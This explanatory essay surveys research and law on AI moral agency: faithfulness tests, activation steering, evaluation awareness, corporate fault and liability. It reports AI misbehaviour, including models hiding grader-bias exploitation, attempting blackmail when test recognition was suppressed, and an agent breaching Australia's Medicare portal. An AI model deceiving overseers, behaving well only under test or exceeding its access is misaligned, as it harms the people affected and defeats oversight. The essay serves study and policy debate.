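Suppose a model writes that a tenant never agreed to let her landlord open her post, and then gives the answer "wrong" with probability 0.9. If changing that reasoning step to "the tenant agreed" lowers the probability to 0.3, the step scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.3, or about 1.10. If the probability stays at 0.9, the step scores zero because it had no effect on the answer.

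*RFEval* (2026) inserts a flawed argument and examines how the model continues. The model counts as faithful if it openly corrects the flaw or follows it to a wrong answer, because in both cases the answer fits the reasoning. It counts as unfaithful if it silently ignores the flaw and answers correctly. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), this benchmark also showed that reinforcement-style training can make reasoning less faithful without reducing accuracy. A model could therefore keep giving the right moral verdicts while its reasoning became a less reliable explanation of them.

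Another way is to alter the question. *Position* (2026), which proposes training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes whatever the model's reasoning called decisive. If a model cites the tenant's refusal but still answers "wrong" when she gives permission, her refusal was not decisive. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model cited location as a key feature, but its answer to an altered question suggested that it had not relied much on location. After training aimed at faithfulness, its reasoning matched its answers better. In another example, the trained model wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion.

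Testers can also add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such additions could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

A model's written argument can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a user mentions that he sees nothing wrong with what the landlord did, and the model then writes an argument about urgent bills and answers "acceptable". Changing the argument might well change the answer, in which case the argument passes the first test. But if removing the user's opinion also changes the answer, the argument fails another test, because it omits the opinion that prompted it. The answer depended on the written reasons, which in turn depended on a wish to agree with the user, or on something that works like one.

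### Finding moral information inside a model

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, which its layers update in turn. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

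In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on small language models that had no training as assistants. Six probes each learned to tell sentences about one type of moral concern, such as care or loyalty, from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. Further probes did the same for dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The dilemma probes averaged 94.2 per cent accuracy across 15 pairs of concerns.

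The six directions were also related to each other. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.26, while that of a comparable set of non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. This suggests that the models distinguish between moral concerns and also represent something the concerns have in common.

Reblitz-Richardson goes further and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself". The accuracy figure doesn't establish this, because each dilemma probe only had to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the sentences, so a probe could rely on any stylistic habit common to all its dilemmas.

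Even a perfect probe would not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. A probe could presumably find the day the landlord's letter arrived, since the model can answer questions about it, but this would not show that the day affected the model's moral verdict. To find out whether information affects a verdict, researchers have to change that information inside the model and check whether the verdict changes.

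### Changing what a model represents

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models from four families. To find a direction for care, they averaged a model's activations on vignettes about care and subtracted the average for other vignettes. In some comparisons, the other vignettes described breaches of convention, which helps to separate moral concerns from social rules in general. They then added the direction to the activations while the model was working:

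new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. These changes shifted the models' moral outputs predictably, which is causal evidence that probes alone cannot provide.

But adding a direction shows only that it can change a verdict, not that it normally does. Removing or replacing a direction that is already active is more informative. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that makes this possible. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then see which words are active inside the model and exchange one for another.

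For example, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" became active inside the model, though it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method also shows that active information may go unused. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was active whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

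An experiment on honesty comes closest to testing a moral reason. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training.

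Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active before the model wrote its report. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, reversing most of the improvement. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25, which counts against the idea that it makes any model less honest. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05 and the removal raised it to 0.23. This result is harder to interpret because the removal also worsened the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48.

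This is good evidence that representations connected with ethics affected what the model did, but weaker evidence about which consideration mattered. An active "honest" direction might reflect a judgment that the reader of the report would be misled, or an expectation that the grader wants honesty. The researchers also removed all 176 directions together, including directions for words about reflection that have no moral content.

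### What models report about themselves

Experimenters can test whether a model can report its own internal states by planting a state and seeing whether the model describes it. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then activated the direction for a word, such as "lightning", while the model read the question. The model named the planted word in most trials. In the "lightning" example, the word did not appear in the reply before the model named it as the thought.

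The same experiment shows how a report can mislead. Without planting a thought, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", which was already active while the model read the question. The report would therefore have reflected a real internal state but been wrong about its source.

Models can report only part of what goes on inside them. The part of a concept's representation that produced these reports accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of its variation. Planting the rest in a model produced few reports, even at much greater strength. The researchers compare the reportable part to access consciousness and take no position on subjective experience. This is a practical problem for attributing moral agency because a consideration might affect a model's choice without the model being able to mention it.

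Another of their experiments resembles the trick that Hall's group played on people. The researchers first established which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the other outcome. The word "BUT" became strongly active inside the model. In 88 per cent of cases, the model still argued for the option it had not preferred, and its written argument gave no sign of the conflict.

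Training affects what a model reports about itself. The word "BUT" was much less active in a version of the model without assistant training, so the conflict seems to come largely from that training. Training can also teach a model to hide things. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its graders and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" were active as it began to answer ordinary questions, including simple multiplication, but not in a similar model without that training. If such a model said it cared only about helping people, that would be poor evidence that it did.

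### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study carried out with OpenAI, examined early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run without safety training. The share of replies in which the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 per cent in the early version to 20.6 per cent in the late one. This measure would miss recognition that the model did not put into words.

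In the same study, researchers trained o3 not to break rules secretly. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but o3's mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Further experiments on o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated reduces covert behaviour. Apollo Research therefore warns that part of the improvement could come from o3 recognising the tests.

Internal evidence can help separate the two explanations. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail someone. It never tried to in 180 runs, but it often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So recognising the test explained some of its good behaviour, but in the large majority of runs it still declined, citing ethical principles.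 As with any other written reason, researchers need to check whether those principles were its actual reasons.

### Evidence that a moral consideration moved a choice

In the case of the sealed letter, the following results together would strongly support the claim that the addressee's refusal moved the model:

- A representation of her refusal is active before the model chooses, and is absent when she has given permission.
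- Replacing it with a representation of permission, without changing the text, leads the model to open the letter. Replacing the weekday makes no difference.
- The same replacement has a similar effect in unfamiliar cases, such as a request to read someone's diary.
- The model cites her refusal as its reason, and stops citing it when the representation changes.
- The model still leaves the letter sealed when it believes that the grader rewards opening it, and when it shows no sign of recognising a test.

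The last result is needed because a model that pursues good grades may also represent her refusal and treat it as a sign that the grader will penalise opening the letter. Replacing the refusal with permission would then change the model's choice, just as it would if the model cared about her wishes. The honesty experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 provides something like the second result, and the promise-keeping experiment on o3 tested for the last, but the experiments used different models and tasks.

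The results may not all agree. If replacing her refusal changes the model's choice but its explanation still refers to a company rule, the explanation is unfaithful, even though her refusal affected the choice.

Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine could still produce all five results if the people it defers to think refusals matter. Detecting this would take another experiment like the one on beliefs about graders. Researchers could train a copy of the model on documents in which most people approve of opening other people's post, and see whether the copy still leaves the letter sealed.

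## Assigning blame when agency is uncertain

When a company or a machine does harm, courts have to decide who pays and whether anyone is guilty, even if researchers do not know why a language model acted as it did and philosophers still disagree about consciousness. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intention, so the law needs rules for deciding what counts as a company's state of mind.

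Suppose it is a crime to send out a vehicle knowing it is unsafe. At a delivery firm, a mechanic knows a van's brakes are failing but thinks the van is staying in the garage. A dispatcher who knows nothing about the brakes sends it out. Depot staff have learned that people who take vans off the road lose their bonuses. The directors know none of this. Whether the firm committed the crime depends on which legal test the court uses.

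### Legal tests of corporate fault

Under the traditional English test, a person's state of mind counts as the company's only if that person is senior enough to be its "directing mind". In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was another person's fault. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that defence, holding that the branch manager was "another person" because only those who controlled the company's affairs acted as the company.

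To apply this test, a court needs evidence of who held real control and what that person knew or did. If that person was at fault, the court attributes the fault to the company. The delivery firm is not guilty because no director knew about the van. The test favours large companies, whose directors are far from the daily work, and it was one reason the manslaughter case over the Herald of Free Enterprise collapsed.

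The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 expanded the group of people whose crimes can make an organisation guilty. If a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within their authority, the organisation is guilty too. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, so the evidence concerns what people do as well as their job titles. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed extending this rule to all crimes. The test still requires an individual to be at fault, so even under the wider version the delivery firm would escape liability unless a senior manager had committed the offence.

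American courts have sometimes combined what different employees know and attributed it to the company. In United States v Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The bank was legally required to report withdrawals of that size but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, and the appeal court upheld the convictions. This test uses what each employee learned at work as evidence and places the fault in the employees taken together. By this test, the delivery firm knew it was sending out an unsafe van, because the mechanic knew half of the fact and the dispatcher knew the other half.

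It is strange to call pooled knowledge of this kind the firm's own. The firm had no procedure for bringing the pieces together, as a board does when it votes on two premises and acts on the conclusion, and its supposed knowledge had no effect on what it did. The jury in the bank's case also had to find that the bank had broken the rule wilfully. Later courts have been reluctant to combine innocent states of mind into a guilty one. In 2010, for instance, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government add together what separate employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

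Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's fault from the organisation itself, by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the whole company or in the part where the offence took place. Evidence could include bonus schemes, internal messages and the way managers handled earlier breaches. The delivery firm's treatment of staff who take vans off the road would be central to the case against it. This test seems closest to French's idea that a company's policies can make an act the company's own, but prosecutors have seldom used the test.

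Failure-to-prevent offences make a company liable without proof of its state of mind. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a business is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, a similar offence has applied to large organisations when someone acting for them commits fraud. A company's evidence of its procedures would include risk assessments, staff training and checks on payments. The fault is the organisation's own omission, but prosecutors must first show that a person committed the underlying crime. The delivery firm would therefore not be guilty under a similar offence covering unsafe vehicles, since neither the mechanic nor the dispatcher knowingly sent out an unsafe van.

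### Why legal fault does not establish moral agency

The delivery firm is guilty if the court pools its employees' knowledge, probably guilty under the Australian test, and not guilty under the others. Yet its capacity to act for moral reasons would not change if it moved its depot to another country. The verdicts differ because lawmakers designed the tests to deter crime and to make convictions fair and practicable, and weighed these aims differently.

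Private law separates fault from moral agency even more clearly. In negligence, a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a clumsy or slow-witted defendant can be liable despite doing their best. List discusses a referee's suggestion that this standard could apply to AI systems. Even if a system understood no moral reasons, the law could hold its owner liable when it behaved unreasonably while serving the owner's purposes, much as employers are liable for their employees' mistakes.

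Tesco's success in court doesn't show that the company lacked moral agency either, since the case didn't settle whether Tesco could judge its own pricing to be unfair. But some evidence that prosecutors collect, such as records of how a company handled warnings, is relevant to moral agency.

### Licences and transfers of liability

List proposes settling who is responsible before an autonomous system goes into use, so that people can't escape blame by saying "the algorithm did it". Regulators would license a system for high-stakes work only if it could itself be held responsible, or if its legal representatives had accepted full responsibility for what it does. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes. Whoever is responsible might need assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. An ambulance service, for example, could automate its dispatching if it accepted full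 responsibility for every dispatch.

At present only the transfer of liability is workable, because no regulator has a test that could show that a system is a responsible moral agent. List describes two ways to build such a system. Designers could program explicit moral rules, which makes compliance easier to check, but nobody has written rules that cover every case. Or they could train the system on examples of good decisions, which may capture moral judgment better but makes reliability harder to verify in advance. Language models have this problem because they learn mostly from examples and feedback.

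In a 2007 discussion of autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that an officer who has to answer for everything a weapon does will sometimes be responsible for acts he could not control. This is a strong objection to transferring blame from a system to a person. It is a weaker objection to transferring liability, because an ambulance service that accepts liability in advance and buys insurance can compensate a victim without anyone accusing it of wrongdoing. List holds that people bear responsibility for a system's actions only through particular roles, such as operating it, authorising its use or designing it. The service's directors might therefore deserve blame for buying an untested dispatcher.

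### Criteria for use that leave agency aside

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks when they behave well enough for use in morally important work. The paper sets responsibility aside, remarking only that it probably lies with designers, companies or regulators collectively. It proposes ten functional criteria and illustrates them with a self-driving public bus:

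- Moral concordance: its behaviour consistently fits widely accepted moral principles.
- Context sensitivity: it adjusts to the morally relevant details of a situation.
- Normative integrity: it keeps to a set of values and resists biases in its training data.
- Metaethical awareness: it respects the fact that people hold different moral views.
- System resilience: it goes on behaving well when someone tries to manipulate it.
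- Trustworthiness: people have good grounds to rely on it, which depends on several of the other criteria.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it, and it changes in response.
- Partial transparency: it gives some insight into how it reached a decision.
- Functional autonomy: it can work independently within ethical limits.
- Moral imagination: it can find good responses that go beyond its training data.

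A regulator can apply a list like this without a theory of moral agency. A tester could check for sensitivity to context, such as whether the bus waits for a running passenger on a quiet evening but drives on if someone aboard needs a hospital. But Brophy admits that many of the criteria are hard to measure in open-ended settings and that current tools cannot guarantee moral competence. In the supporting demonstration, ChatGPT-4o reasons about hypothetical bus scenarios, which shows little about how a system would drive. Models also sometimes behave better when they detect a test, so a good record in trials may not predict how a system behaves on the road.

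Brophy's treatment of explanations is more worrying. Since a model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its decision, Brophy would accept "sound confabulation", an understandable after-the-fact explanation that gives good moral grounds. This might reassure passengers, but after a crash an investigator needs to know why the bus actually braked late. List supports a different proposal, the "ethical black box" of the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store sensor readings and internal data so that investigators could reconstruct the decision. With a language model, interpreting the recorded data would be harder than recording it.

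In 2020, Behdadi and Munthe proposed asking how far machines should take part in human practices. For example, a hospital might ask whether a program should decide which patients a nurse sees first, what the program would have to explain, and who could overrule it. The answers could differ for a program that only reminds patients of appointments. Brophy's criteria could help answer these questions, but they are too general to determine how much corrigibility or transparency a given job requires.

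### Legal personhood

Some proposals would make an AI system itself liable. In 2017 a report for the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. List notes that supporters had practical reasons, for example that each robot could carry its own insurance and a victim could claim against it. In 2020 the Parliament took the opposite position in a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

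Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for particular purposes. On their view, nobody has to discover whether a machine really is a person, and lawmakers can grant some parts of the bundle without the others. They might let a trading program make contracts and sanction it for breaking them, without giving it a vote or protection from deletion. Leibo and colleagues also warn that designers can exploit people's tendency to treat machines as people. Their approach suits legal personhood, which companies have had for centuries, but giving a program duties does not make it able to act for moral reasons.

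Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also exclude things such as animals and inanimate objects, and North Dakota changed its legal definition of a person in 2023 to exclude artificial intelligence. Anyone harmed by an AI system in one of these states therefore has to sue the people or companies behind it. These laws do not settle whether a system is a moral agent. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent, so something could in principle be a moral agent without being a legal person.

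### The Medicare portal

In an incident in Australia, an AI agent did something that would probably be a crime if a person did it knowingly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

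Australian ministers described the agent as if it were a human intruder. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence", and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The agent's persistence is some evidence that it was pursuing a goal, but doesn't show whether it could have recognised a moral reason to stop.

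OpenAI had to explain the incident. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), it said that "our models took actions we did not intend". The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox that staff first opened the next day. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The government also had to explain itself, because its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

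No one faced criminal charges. A government taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, and several Australian experts called for a prosecution. By November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

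The older tests of corporate fault would be hard to apply here. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI has said it learned of the breach only in August, and if that is true, no directing mind of the company had the necessary knowledge in June. Pooling what its employees knew would not supply that knowledge, since none of them knew about the break-in. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI's culture tolerated running AI agents on the open internet without the usual safeguards. But the Criminal Code attributes the acts of employees, agents and officers to their company, and a court would probably not count software as an "agent" in that sense.

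In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider reforming the criminal law on AI. One suggested reform was a failure-to-prevent offence for companies responsible for developing "an AI model that engages in harmful conduct" if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The UK's failure-to-prevent offences require a person to have committed the underlying crime, whereas this wording requires only harmful conduct by a model. A court could therefore convict the developer without deciding whether the model knew or intended anything.

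The Australian government also plans to create a regulator and make reporting of such incidents mandatory, with a bill due in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify victims. This discretion means harm can go unanswered because nobody outside the company hears of it.

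### How sure one has to be

A regulator who has to decide whether to treat a system as a moral agent can make two mistakes. A false attribution blames something that cannot be responsible and may let people escape. A missed attribution treats a responsible agent as a mere tool. Let F be the cost of a false attribution, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that the system is a moral agent. If correct decisions cost nothing, attributing agency has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and withholding it has an expected cost of pM. Attribution is the cheaper choice when

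p > F / (F + M)

If a false attribution of agency carries a loss of 3 and a missed one a loss of 1, attributing agency minimises expected loss only when the probability of agency is at least 0.75. For a system with a 60 per cent chance of being a moral agent, the expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from attributing agency and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from withholding it. At 80 per cent, the figures are 0.6 and 0.8, so attribution has the lower expected loss. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be 0.25.

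The formula is only as reliable as the probability used in it, and disagreement about consciousness can limit how high that probability goes. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that moral agency requires consciousness, and a 5 per cent chance that a certain system is conscious. Even if the system passes every test of its other capacities, the probability that it is a moral agent is at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. If the threshold is 0.75, no behavioural result could justify treating the system as a moral agent unless the regulator also changed their mind about consciousness or about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

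The losses from each kind of error, unlike the facts about consciousness, are partly under the law's control. A false attribution does most damage when blaming the machine reduces what its maker owes. If the maker has to pay in any case, F might fall from 3 to 0.5. A missed attribution also matters less once victims receive compensation, so M might fall from 1 to 0.25. The threshold would then change little, to about 0.67. But the regulator's highest possible expected loss when choosing the less harmful option, FM/(F + M), would fall from 0.75 to about 0.17. Settling liability first therefore makes either kind of error about moral agency much less serious.

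### Excuses and unanswered harms

Companies have already tried to disclaim responsibility for their software. In a case decided in 2024, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, but the airline refused to pay it. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute the claim on other grounds, such as that the harm was unforeseeable.

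The public may be more receptive to this kind of excuse than the tribunal was, since people in one experiment seemed to blame a system's human user less when the system was more sophisticated. If the law held that making a machine responsible never reduces anyone else's liability, people would have much less incentive to use the excuse. Corporate law already works similarly. Under the UK's senior-manager rule, the organisation is guilty in addition to the manager, so convicting the organisation doesn't help a guilty manager.

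The opposite fear is that no one will answer for a harm because everyone involved took proper care. For current AI systems, strict liability addresses most of this concern, and engineers can still retrain or shut down the system, as Floridi and Sanders proposed for sources of harm. But strict liability does not supply an agent that accepts the blame. If a system really were a moral agent, leaving it out would be a mistake about who did wrong, but would do less practical harm than a rule that let a developer blame its model. While the evidence of moral agency remains weak, wrongly excusing people therefore seems the more serious danger.

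Strict liability fails when there is no owner a court can reach. List mentions that systems could evolve in an artificial environment and have no human designer or operator. A more ordinary case would be a trading program that keeps running after the company that launched it goes bankrupt. Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries by allowing claims against a ship itself, which a court can seize and sell to pay creditors when the owner is overseas or unknown. A court could treat the trading program's account the same way, without anyone having to think that either the ship or the program had done wrong.
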